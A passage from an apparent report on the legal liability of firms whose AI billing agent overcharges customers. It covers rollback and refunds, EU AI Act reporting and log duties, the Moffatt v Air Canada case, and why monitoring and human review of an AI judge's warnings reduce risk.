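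| UK data protection law | Binding | Probably not, unless the effect on a customer is significant | None for a rollback | Yes, if the customer asks and the right applies |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Yes, if the firm adopts it | None | For high-stakes actions, but not for a rollback |
| NIST's framework | Voluntary | Yes, if the firm adopts it | None | No, but someone must be responsible |

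Ordinary contract and consumer law matters most here, because customers can generally recover money they did not owe. Each further day would add 100 customers and $8,000 in charges, which the firm could no longer call an undiscovered mistake. The firm should roll back on day three, save the faulty version, and refund all 300 customers without waiting for them to complain. It should also search for other affected customers, since it may not have found them all.

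The result would be different if the agent were high-risk and the postponed rules were in force. The provider would have to correct the fault immediately if it put the system in breach of the Act. Small overcharges would probably not count as a serious incident, but if they did, the report would be due by day 18.

The firm also needs to keep records long enough to deal with later claims. Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Six months would cover nearly all disputed card charges, but not a case as long as Jake Moffatt's against Air Canada. A firm should therefore keep the relevant logs until a dispute ends, even if it normally deletes them sooner.

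### Whether looking for faults raises liability

Some managers may worry, with some reason, that monitoring creates evidence against the firm. The AI Act's deadlines for reporting incidents run from the day a firm becomes aware of an incident, so a firm that monitors more closely may have to report sooner. In many US states, a court can add punitive damages if a company knew of a danger and consciously ignored it, and an internal audit could help prove that it knew.

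But a firm gains little protection from not looking for problems. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect it didn't know about. A court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence at a claimant's request, and may presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. Articles 20 and 26 of the AI Act apply when a firm has "reason to consider" that something is wrong, so unread complaints could be enough to trigger them. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal held Air Canada liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt did not have to prove that the airline knew about the wrong answer.

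The billing example shows why early knowledge usually helps. A firm that finds the fault and stops it on day three owes $24,000. Even if the audit somehow led a court to triple that amount, the firm would pay only $72,000. A firm that does no monitoring and learns of the fault from disputes on day 45 owes $360,000 to 4,500 customers. A firm that finds the fault on day three but leaves the agent running until day 45 is in the worst position, because it owes the same $360,000 and knowingly allowed 4,200 of the overcharges.

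Laws can reduce the remaining disincentive by rewarding firms that find their own faults. Texas's AI law protects a firm that discovers a violation through testing, or through internal review if the firm substantially follows NIST's framework for generative AI. It is hard to measure how many firms avoid testing for fear of liability, because a firm that did not test has no results to disclose.

A company takes on more risk if it records warnings that nobody reads. The food-ordering agent's release gate, for example, ignored the judge's notes about bugs. If an agent like that overcharged customers, their lawyers could argue that the company had the warnings and did nothing. A firm that stores a judge's notes should give a named person a deadline for reviewing them and the authority to pause the agent.
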